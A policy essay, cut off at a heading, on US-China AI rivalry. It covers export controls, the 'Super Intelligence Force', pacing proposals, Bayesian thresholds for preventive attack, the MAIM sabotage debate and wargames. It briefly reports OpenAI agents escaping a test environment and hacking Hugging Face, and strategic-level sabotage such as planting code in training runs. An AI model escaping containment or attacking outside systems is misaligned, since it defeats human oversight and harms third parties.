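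Fear of China may also have helped to end the ban. Investors warned that it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. It is doubtful that the ban helped them catch up in research. Moonshot released Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable returned, so it must have done most of the training before or during the ban, and the ban did not stop Anthropic's researchers from working on new models. The investors' warning is more convincing about customers, because a foreign company that lost Fable overnight had a good reason to keep a Chinese model it could run on its own machines.

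### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In a social media post, which Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes at length, Trump wrote that the force would coordinate the federal government's efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and would protect Americans' interests. Its members also include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the government's personnel director. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

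Trump's post set no deadline and gave the force no specific powers. Later press accounts describe a charter that gives the force 120 days to report to the president. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists mostly domestic subjects for the force to consider, even though the head of American intelligence is well placed to compare American and Chinese projects, with access to more secret material about China's than almost anyone. The subjects include risks to banks, power, transport, farming and water, as well as biosecurity, civil liberties and the consequences of too much regulation. The force will also consider whether the law should require AI labs to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Washington could learn a good deal about American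 labs from such reports, but nothing about Chinese ones.

The trigger was also American: a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face. Researchers then found similar incidents, and calls for regulation increased. Trump promised a task force in September and announced it five days after AI executives signed his voluntary accord.

The Trump administration cites China mainly as a reason to move quickly. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that falling behind would increase the danger from known and unknown adversaries, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. He gave no public evidence of how close those adversaries were. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the administration also argues that excessive regulation could make the United States less competitive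 against China. Two House Democrats, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, doubted that the Super Intelligence Force would produce a lasting strategy or concrete protections.

In *Locked Down*, an August essay, Leicht had already described control over American AI policy as moving from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. He attributes the shift to what the models can do, such as attack critical infrastructure, rather than to China's progress. Clayton's appointment fits that account. So does the Justice Department's own task force, announced in November. Novak writes in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that it is supposed to keep foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI.

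### What Beijing did

China began trying to make its own advanced chips long before the current race. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and added a third round of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in May 2024. American export controls made the policy more urgent. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should rely on itself for AI, including its chips and basic software.

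Chinese officials had better public evidence for their fear of being cut off from chips than American officials had for many of their own fears. The US government publishes its export rules, so Chinese officials could read which chips China could no longer buy, while American officials often had to guess what a Chinese lab might build next.

Other Chinese measures rested on weaker evidence. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20 that could let someone track or disable the chips remotely. Nvidia denied that there were any, and the regulator published no proof. The regulator had some grounds for concern, because members of Congress had proposed requiring American chips to report their location. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying H20s. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had insulted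 senior Chinese officials and contributed to the decision.

In November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. When Washington approved H200 sales the next month, Chinese customs at first blocked the chips, but the government then let a few large companies buy some. Beijing wanted its labs to have enough computing power to compete and its chipmakers to have customers, but it could not fully achieve both.

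Soon after DeepSeek's success, Chinese authorities told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025. Officials feared that travelers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive and use him as a bargaining chip. The second fear had a precedent. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive, at Washington's request, and she spent nearly three years fighting extradition. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees also had to hand over their passports.

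Beijing has tightened its control over foreign deals. In December 2025 Meta agreed to pay more than $2 billion for Manus, a maker of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. China's Commerce Ministry opened a review in January, and in April 2026 the government prohibited the deal, apparently because it worried that other start-ups would move abroad and take their technology and staff with them. Washington had already restricted investment in Chinese AI. In late 2024 the Treasury barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop the most computationally demanding AI models, because officials feared that American money and advice would strengthen Chinese AI.

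In September 2026 China's Foreign Ministry rejected American calls for a slowdown, dismissing "threat narratives" as "fearmongering" and "malicious competition", according to *The Black Box Problem* (2026) in the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily. Those phrases could mean that Beijing opposes slowing down, or that it resents American executives who name China as the reason they can't slow down further. A joint slowdown would still be possible in the second case.

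### Does threat perception explain the record?

Washington tightened chip controls when Chinese models were close to American ones and relaxed them after the gap grew, which fits fairly well with the idea that fear of China's AI was the main cause of American policy. On Epoch AI's index, the gap was near its smallest in early 2025, shortly before Washington restricted H20 sales, and about three times as wide by November, shortly before it allowed H200 sales. But officials justified the H200 decision by emphasizing how strong Huawei had become, not by saying that China had fallen behind.

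Commercial motives explain the H200 decision more directly. Nvidia wanted the sales, and the Treasury would get a quarter of the proceeds. Trump also had a trade truce to protect. In October 2025 Beijing had threatened to restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and the two presidents had agreed to a pause. Fear of Chinese control over minerals, rather than of Chinese AI, may therefore have been a reason to allow the sale.

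Washington's blacklisting of Anthropic is also hard to explain if its main concern is beating China, because Anthropic is one of the labs keeping the US ahead. The Pentagon could reply that it needs suppliers who won't restrict how it uses their products in a war. It had other suppliers to choose from, since in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

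Public opinion at home also affects policy. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the order renamed AI in an attempt to improve the technology's image when many Americans blamed it for high electricity prices and lost jobs. The order's statement of purpose praises American innovation at length and does not mention China.

Beijing also weighs other interests against its fear of the United States. It lets Chinese labs publish models that American companies and agencies can use, which it probably would not do if it thought only about the military balance. It has so far accepted that risk because open models win the labs customers and influence abroad.

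Fear of the rival seems to explain why both governments pay so much attention to AI. It explains their specific policies less well, because almost every faction can use it to support its own position. In Washington alone, chip sellers, opponents of chip sales, the labs, the labs' critics and the intelligence agencies have all argued that their preferred policy is the way to beat China.

### The pacing dispute

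In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI labs to slow the development of more capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed it within a day and Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", as Fat Tail Daily reported. Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led Chinese ones, because slowing further would let projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. He therefore wanted to make the lead as large as possible.

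A simple calculation shows what his limit implies. Let L be the American lead, measured in months of progress at the normal pace, and M the smallest lead the United States would accept. During the slowdown, American labs work at a fraction f of their normal speed and Chinese labs at a fraction g. If g is larger than f, the slowdown can last

T = (L − M) / (g − f) months

With a seven-month lead and a minimum acceptable lead of three months, American labs could give up four months. They could work at half speed for eight months, or stop completely for four, while Chinese labs continued as before. Neither option would allow enough time for a long research program on AI safety, but either might allow enough to fix the weaknesses that let OpenAI's agents escape.

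The best reply to Amodei is that an American slowdown would slow Chinese labs too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lot of China's progress is "being pulled along by ours" (Burg and Jekielek, 2026, *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns*). If American labs slowed to half speed and Chinese labs slowed to three-quarters as a result, the same American lead would last 16 months instead of eight.

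Kokotajlo is probably right that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese labs, since they learn from American models and publications. The size of the effect is much less certain. A lab that is seven months behind still has seven months of American progress to copy or learn from, so a slowdown might take most of a year to affect it fully. The gap widened in 2025 despite distillation, but that doesn't show how fast Chinese labs would advance without American models to copy.

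Trump rejected pacing altogether. According to Fat Tail Daily, he called it a "conspiracy" that favored China in a phone call to Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference. David Sacks, his former AI czar, accused the companies of trying to form a cartel. Trump has also ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

The refusal has a serious argument behind it. A slowdown is easy to see in the United States, where employees and journalists talk, but harder to confirm in China. If American labs slowed down and Chinese labs secretly did not, Washington might find out only when a stronger Chinese model appeared. China's hostile response to an American executive's essay in September gave Trump's position some support, but it is weak evidence of how Beijing would answer a formal offer from an American president. Sacks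 also has a point that rival companies may harm their customers by agreeing to release better products more slowly, whatever their reasons.

The best reply to Trump is that being first did not prevent the accidents of 2026. The agents that hacked Hugging Face and the model that the Commerce Department pulled from the market in June both came from leading American labs. That ban also weakens his claim that slowing down would be intolerable, because his own government took America's most advanced public model offline for almost three weeks and the United States kept its lead. Huang, who sided with Trump, sells chips to nearly everyone in the race and would lose money if it slowed.

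Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, argues that no lead would ever persuade Washington to slow down. People she met there wanted stricter export controls and measures against distillation to widen the lead and make slowing down more comfortable. None of them could say how large a lead would be enough, and she infers from American policies that the answer is always "further". On this view, the required lead keeps rising with the actual one, so the time available for a slowdown never grows. Some ways to widen the lead, such as using AI to speed up AI research, would also accelerate the development that Amodei wants to slow.

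She traces the problem to several beliefs about China that persist however well American models score. They concern the inputs to AI, such as talent, electricity and data, and its outputs, such as open models and widespread use. She asks whether each of these factors would let China overtake the United States during a slowdown, and finds that talent, electricity and data would not.

Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although Americans often point to prominent researchers who have returned to China. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do. But the 87 had all left China by 2019, so they are weak evidence about younger researchers who never left, and DeepSeek showed how capable such researchers can be. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and Chinese companies rarely share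 data with each other, which undercuts the assumption that China's size and surveillance give it a data advantage.

A defender of Amodei could answer that a government can rationally want a large margin, because the size of the lead is uncertain and changes over time. Epoch's measurements since 2023 have ranged from 4 to 14 months. If Washington insisted on keeping a three-month lead, the US could develop AI at half speed for two months at the low end of that range and 22 months at the high end. An official who can't be sure which is closer to the truth, and who can't see China's unreleased models, has some reason to ask for a larger margin.

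That reply gives a reason to want a large lead, but not to leave its size undefined. Supporters of "get ahead first" could answer Qian by specifying in advance how large a lead they want, which index would measure it, and what they would do once the United States reached it. Until someone does, her prediction that the phrase will become a permanent argument against slowing down looks sound.

### What voters think

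American voters seem less worried than their government about AI development slowing down. In a Quinnipiac University poll reported in September 2026, 71% preferred stricter AI guardrails. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, about 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules.

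Concern about China does not necessarily make people oppose restraint. In 2018 the researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans whether the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Respondents weakly favored both, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, so many apparently saw no contradiction between competing with China and cooperating with it.

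None of these polls measures how much the China argument changes support for regulation. A pollster could test this by presenting the argument to a random half of respondents and then asking everyone about the same proposed law. The 2018 answers also predate ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and opinions may have changed now that the rivalry is in the news every week.

Politicians may test the argument before pollsters do. In November 2026 Democrats won at least 54 seats in the Senate and 252 in the House, according to Novak. When they take control in January, their committees can demand the evidence behind the June suspension and the H200 sale.

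## Could fear of a rival's project lead to sabotage or attack?

Covert sabotage of an AI project is quite plausible, because states already hack one another and can usually tolerate the consequences of being caught. An open attack on the data centers of a nuclear-armed rival is much less likely. The danger would grow if a government believed that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. That belief could easily be wrong, and the government might have to act before it could check.

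### Why attack a rival that has done nothing yet?

States launch preventive attacks to keep a rival from growing stronger, and preemptive ones to stop an attack that looks imminent. The political scientist James Fearon explained the logic of prevention in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is destructive, so there is nearly always some bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes fight anyway is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. Another is that a state that is growing stronger can't make a believable promise to leave its rival alone later.

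Suppose a state would have a 70% chance of winning a war today but only a 20% chance next year. Fighting would also do it damage equal to a tenth of what is at stake. Fighting today is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and fighting next year would be worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. To prevent a war today, the rising rival would have to promise the declining state a share of 0.6 and keep that promise next year, when an offer of 0.1 would be enough to prevent war. If the declining state doesn't believe the promise, it attacks, even though both sides would have preferred the deal.

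Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be an extreme case of this problem if it brought a decisive advantage. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise not to use it to overthrow the Chinese government that would still bind the United States once nobody could punish it for breaking its word. He mentions one possible exception, which is that American labs could train their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Beijing would have to be able to check this, and Washington might not want to accept such a strict limit.

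AI may also make Fearon's first problem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could disagree about who is stronger and each expect to win. One might even enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) studies what happens when a state chooses whether to arm and its rival can see the choice only imperfectly. If the rival could see everything, the threat of attack would usually deter the state from arming. When programs are hard to see, a state may try to arm in secret and its rival may attack on suspicion alone, so some attacks will target programs that don't exist.

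The paper's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Iraq no longer had an active nuclear weapons program. Saddam Hussein later told an FBI interrogator that he had kept inspectors out partly because he did not want Iran to see how weak he was.

AI companies, like Saddam, have a motive to exaggerate, in their case because investors pay for the prospect of a breakthrough. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei and Sam Altman on how AI could speed up its own development, and argues that states can't base their security on the hope that such companies are wrong. Executives who tell investors that superintelligence is near may therefore also be giving foreign militaries an argument for attacking.

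In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe modeled a state that watches a rival's nuclear program over several years but can't see it clearly. They found that the program's estimated time to completion predicts attack better than its mere existence. Waiting often makes sense because the rival's scientists may fail or the two governments may reach a deal, and either would make war unnecessary.

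The United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964, under Kennedy and Johnson, and sounded out Moscow about joint action. In August 1964 American intelligence judged that China probably would not test a bomb before the end of the year. In September Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test than launch an unprovoked attack. By the end of that month officials thought a test might be close, but the United States still did not attack, and China tested its first bomb on October 16. An attack becomes more likely as a rival's project nears completion, but it is not certain, even when the rival has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

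### How sure would a government have to be?

Let b be the probability, in a government's judgment, that its rival is close to a decisive success. Suppose that an undetected success by the rival would cost the government 100, that an attack costs 20, and that an attack works half the time. If the government does nothing, its expected loss is 100b. If it attacks, it pays 20 and still suffers the larger loss half the time, so its expected loss is 20 + 50b. Attacking pays when

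20 + 50b < 100b, which gives b > 0.4

With these invented numbers, the government should therefore attack once its belief exceeds 40%. In general, the threshold is what the government would lose by attacking, divided by the product of the attack's chance of working and the loss it would prevent. The formula shows which facts a government would need.

Suppose the government initially sees a 10% chance that its rival is close. It has a source that gives a warning 80% of the time when the rival is close and 20% of the time when it isn't. A warning multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, or 31%, which is still below the threshold. A second, independent warning multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 9, or 64%.

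Two fairly good reports are enough to make an attack seem necessary when it would have been a bad idea without them. Even with both reports, there is a 36% chance that the rival isn't close and the attack is a mistake.

The rise from 31% to 64% also assumes that the second warning is independent of the first. Two agencies may have talked to the same defector, or one may have read the other's report.

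| How the second warning relates to the first | Belief that the rival is close | Does attack pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | Yes |
| Even chance that it merely repeats the first | 40% | Exactly on the threshold |
| Certainly repeats the first | 31% | No |

In the middle row, the government would receive both warnings 72% of the time if the rival were close and 12% of the time if it weren't, so together they multiply the odds that the rival is close by 6 instead of 16. With these numbers, the decision depends on whether the second report is more likely than not to be a copy.

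Intelligence agencies have made this mistake before. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and the Americans circulated almost 100 reports based on what he said. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the American judgment about the laboratories had rested almost entirely on his account. He later admitted making the story up.

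The claims about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips raise the same question, because the US official who repeated them in February 2026 may have relied on the earlier news report. An outside study later supported part of the official's claim, but a government deciding whether to attack might not be able to wait nine months for one.

The threshold also moves a long way when the circumstances change.

| Circumstances | Attack pays above |
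|---|---|
| Original example | 40% |
| Covert cyberattack that costs 5 and works a quarter of the time | 20% |
| Rival spreads out its computers, so an attack costing 20 works a quarter of the time | 80% |
| Better defenses halve the loss from the rival's success | 80% |
| Likely retaliation raises the cost of attack to 50 | Never |

A cheap cyberattack is worth trying after a single warning, even though it will probably fail, so a frightened government would probably try sabotage long before it considered missiles. The fourth row shows how the resilience Frelinger and Mueller recommend could also make an attack less tempting.

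Now suppose the government has received two independent warnings and can wait a month for a third report before deciding. Attacking now gives an expected loss of 52. Waiting, and attacking only if the third report is also a warning, reduces the expected loss to about 50, provided the rival doesn't finish in the meantime. That small advantage disappears if a rival that is close has more than about a 7.5% chance of finishing within the month. A government that thinks it has only weeks may therefore attack on evidence that it could wait to confirm if it thought it had years.

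### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for managing this danger comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who has since joined Meta to lead its AI work. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares attack because the other could destroy it in return.

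MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast is that states will sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance, and the paper claims this already describes the great powers' situation. The recommendation is that governments should make the standoff more stable by agreeing on what would provoke sabotage and how it would escalate. Someone could accept the forecast and still think encouraging sabotage is a terrible idea.

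The proposed responses escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, and then to bombing data centers only if those fail. A worried state would need to know more about its rival's project at each step.

| Step | What the attacker would need to know |
|---|---|
| Spying | Which companies and institutes to watch |
| Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run | Which systems matter and how to get into them |
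| Open cyberattack on data centers or their power supply | Where the project runs and how quickly it could recover |
| Missile strike or other physical attack | Every important site, whether copies of the model exist elsewhere, and how the rival would respond |

Before doing anything more aggressive than spying, a government would also have to judge how close its rival was to a decisive advantage. This is b in the calculation, and it is the hardest item to learn because a list of the rival's buildings doesn't reveal it.

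Delaney's version of the ladder goes beyond attacks on data centers to include the assassination of leading AI researchers, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear explosions high above the United States to destroy electronics over a wide area. He thinks the steps at the top of the ladder are much less likely than those at the bottom. Cyberattacks are already common between states, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms.

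Under MAIM, a state would strike before its rival had done any harm, whereas under mutual assured destruction it uses its weapons only after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such preemption to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They don't expect MAIM to last as long as nuclear deterrence has. It is meant to delay superintelligence for some years, until states have better ways of checking on one another.

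The comparison with Iran is also limited because Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025, whereas the United States and China both have them. Iraq and Syria had none either when Israel bombed their reactors in 1981 and 2007.

### What the critics say

Several critics doubt that governments could see enough of each other's progress for MAIM to work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM depends on nations observing one another's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja agree in the same magazine, which Hendrycks edits, that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but they reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM.

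That reply is fair, but it isn't enough to defend the proposal, because a policy of attacking certain projects and sparing others requires better information than most policies do. The record so far isn't encouraging. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model online two months before R1, and R1 still surprised Washington. China may have an easier task, since Delaney thinks American labs probably can't stop Chinese spies from tracking their technical progress. But he also notes that influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. They could therefore know exactly what an American lab was doing and still not think it mattered.

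Another dispute is about red lines, the points at which a state would attack. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. The clearest proposed red line is the point at which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own, with each generation designing the next. Hendrycks and Khoja think a huge number of AIs doing this would clearly justify disruption.

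It is much harder to tell when such a fleet exists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the early stages have arguably begun, because programs that write code already play a crucial part in AI engineering. Delaney adds that a country could approach the line gradually, making each training run slightly larger than the last, so that its rival never had an obvious moment to object.

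Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. American generals have hinted that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russia would probably fly its aircraft more boldly near NATO countries if it knew that nobody would ever shoot them down.

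These examples work partly because both sides can recognize the forbidden act. Everyone would know if the grid failed or a jet crossed a border. Staff at an American lab might disagree about whether its AI was now doing research on its own, and Beijing would have to judge from outside. Vague threats would probably discourage the most blatant racing, but they give a cautious lab little idea of what to avoid.

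There may also be too little time to respond. David Abecassis, a critic at MIRI, argues that self-improving AI could become superintelligent within days or weeks, before a rival could act. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts put the process at months to years. That would leave time for a cyberattack and perhaps for negotiation. If Abecassis is right, a state relying on sabotage would have to set its red line much earlier, when the evidence was weaker and the activity looked more like ordinary business.

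Even a government with good information might not be able to stop its rival. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent any attack, so a state that feared sabotage would have a reason to hurry. Delaney adds that developers could move into hardened underground sites or train a model across many scattered data centers.

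Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI is still very exposed. The data centers are enormous and give off so much heat that they would be hard to put underground. Security at most labs is lax. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Moving everything would take time and money that a lab could otherwise spend on research, so the threat of sabotage might slow a project even if nobody carried it out.

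Delaney suggests a subtler kind of sabotage, in which Chinese agents hide malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The Pentagon might then hesitate to trust the finished model with anything important. This seems one of the more credible forms of MAIM, because the attacker doesn't need to destroy anything or even plant the code.

Past sabotage has had mixed results. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and was soon producing more enriched uranium than before. A similar delay might matter much more in AI, where the leading countries are only months apart, but it would not stop a rival permanently.

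Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND question whether the threat of sabotage would deter a government. They argue that it would lose roughly as much by abandoning its AI program as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government that continued would also have to spend heavily on protection, and that ignoring repeated warnings would confirm its hostility. Its rivals could then consider harsher measures. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM could steer a rival away from the riskiest methods even if it didn't stop the project. This is a sensible defense of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but that is a weaker claim than the word "deterrence" suggests.

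In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Delaney, Peter Wildeford doubts that MAIM can match the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it needs neither, because the threat is that the project will fail, whoever is responsible. That answers the criticism for covert sabotage, but it doesn't address retaliation by the state whose project is attacked, which is the main reason not to attack. Delaney thinks Beijing would reasonably fear fierce American retaliation for strikes on US soil. Data centers also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack meant only to slow AI research might look like the start of a general war.

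Better security could make things worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a state could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. The less drastic option in the earlier table, which is worthwhile above 20%, would disappear, leaving only the more drastic ones. Delaney's policies for people who favor MAIM therefore include labs not aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity and building data centers in remote places, where an attacker could destroy them without killing many people. People who would rather see the United States race should want hardened sites and a public commitment to severe retaliation.

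Deliberately weak security might also make an attack less likely, because if a follower can keep stealing the leader's models, the leader may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. But China has fewer chips than the US to run stolen models on. Criminals and terrorists could also exploit the weak security, so it is hard to imagine any American government adopting this policy.

### Would nuclear-armed states go that far?

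RAND has examined the question most directly. In a 2025 working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash identified the factors that make preventive attack more likely and applied them to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyzes three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

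RAND's finding reverses the usual assumption that the country that is behind would be the one to attack. One plausible explanation is that a state with AGI would know the stakes because it had seen what AGI can do. AI might also help it plan an attack. If that help reduced the cost of attack from 20 to 10 and raised the chance of success from 50% to 80%, the threshold for attacking would fall from 40% to 12.5%. American planners worry about what China might do if it fell far behind, but RAND's finding implies that Chinese planners have at least as much reason to worry about what the United States might do if China were about to catch up.

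The danger also depends on what leaders believe about AI. Import AI, a newsletter that covered the RAND study, saw a dilemma for government advisers. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but not telling them seems crazy. People who want a treaty face a similar problem, since the arguments that persuade a president to negotiate over superintelligence could also persuade him to bomb a data center.

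*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper whose three authors include the two who wrote *Against racing to AGI*, gives reasons to expect restraint. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That complacency is dangerous if it leads them to neglect safety, but it also makes them less likely to start a war. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's program. Strikes on data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power over research that looked harmless, and the authors find it hard to imagine either country doing that.

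The same paper explains why they might do it anyway. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war over a change in the balance of power. Either country might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and already divides the two countries. A race could turn a crisis there into a war. Delaney adds that once the two were fighting over Taiwan, attacks on data centers in the United States would seem less outlandish.

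How much a country would lose by waiting depends on whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear weapons. If it could find every submarine and mobile missile, or build a perfect missile defense, the country would lose its deterrent, and 100 would be a reasonable number for the loss. If it couldn't, China would still have its deterrent after an American breakthrough, and the loss would be much smaller. Fearon himself takes the second view, arguing in a 2025 essay for a RAND volume that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Delaney also thinks early superintelligence would struggle to defeat them. Governments can disconnect nuclear command systems from outside networks, and even a clever plan to disable the launchers would probably leave dozens of warheads. But a leader who wasn't sure the deterrent would survive could still be quick to act in a crisis.

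Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the chain of events, with the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

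These are one analyst's guesses. Lowering each by ten percentage points reduces their product from 25% to 15%, and raising each by ten increases it to 39%. The 25% is the chance that MAIM slows the race down. The chance of an attack is 42%, the product of the first two figures. That includes a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, which is presumably the worst outcome. His definition of an attack includes hacking, though, so most of the 42% needn't involve missiles.

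Russia may be more likely to attack than China. Delaney thinks Russia has more reason to sabotage AI projects because it can't compete by building its own. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. An agreement between the US and China about red lines would not reassure Russia.

### What players do in simulated races

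Nobody has yet fought a war over AI, so some researchers have used games to study how one might start. In the tabletop exercise *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to develop "radically transformative AI". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. An outside specialist conducted structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

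The facilitators recalled that races often split the players into national blocs, with American companies siding with Washington and Chinese ones with Beijing. The losing bloc then often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Before then, players used force mostly over Taiwan. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

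Espionage was far more common than war in the games. Players stole model weights or secret algorithms in nearly every kind of game, and teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so there were several winners. That fits the idea that theft can keep a race close enough to make an attack unnecessary. Even when players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust one another and often resorted to deception.

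The facilitators say that running the games has made them much more concerned about a direct military conflict over AI. They also came to think that a good outcome depends on an agreement that guarantees the independence of both democratic and nondemocratic governments. In Fearon's theory, a rising state will struggle to make that promise believable, but players could at least write it into an agreement before anyone had won.

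The games can help find ways in which a race might go wrong, but they can't show how likely each one is. "Often" here reflects the memories of three people, who may remember a war better than a compromise. The game's designers also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks, and its rules lead players to expect transformative AI. Real officials may not expect it, so the games leave out the restraint that their doubt would bring. The 43 games averaged about four and a half hours, and in that time players made decisions that would take governments years. Ordering an attack is also easier in a game because nobody dies.

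The players' knowledge of the people they portrayed is another limit. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even American participants had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, and they presumably found it at least as hard to play members of the Politburo. The facilitators found China generally more consistent and rational than the United States in its efforts to reduce risk, but this may reflect the players' assumptions about China more than how China would behave.

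RAND's Infinite Potential series of AGI crisis games has a narrower design. Players act as the senior officials who advise an American president on national security, and they respond to an AI emergency. This is a better way to find out what such officials would want to know before recommending an attack, especially if some of the players have held similar jobs. It is a poor guide to what Beijing would do, because the scenario's writers choose China's moves. A group of Americans could agree that a limited strike on a data center would send a clear message, without any player representing China to show how Beijing might interpret it.

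## Could a large AI project be kept secret from the other side?

Neither government could easily hide a data center big enough for one of today's largest training runs, but either would have a much better chance of hiding what the data center was doing. A rival could know the address and the power supply for years without learning which model was inside or how good it was. Better chips and methods will also make projects smaller and therefore easier to hide.

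### How large is a frontier project?

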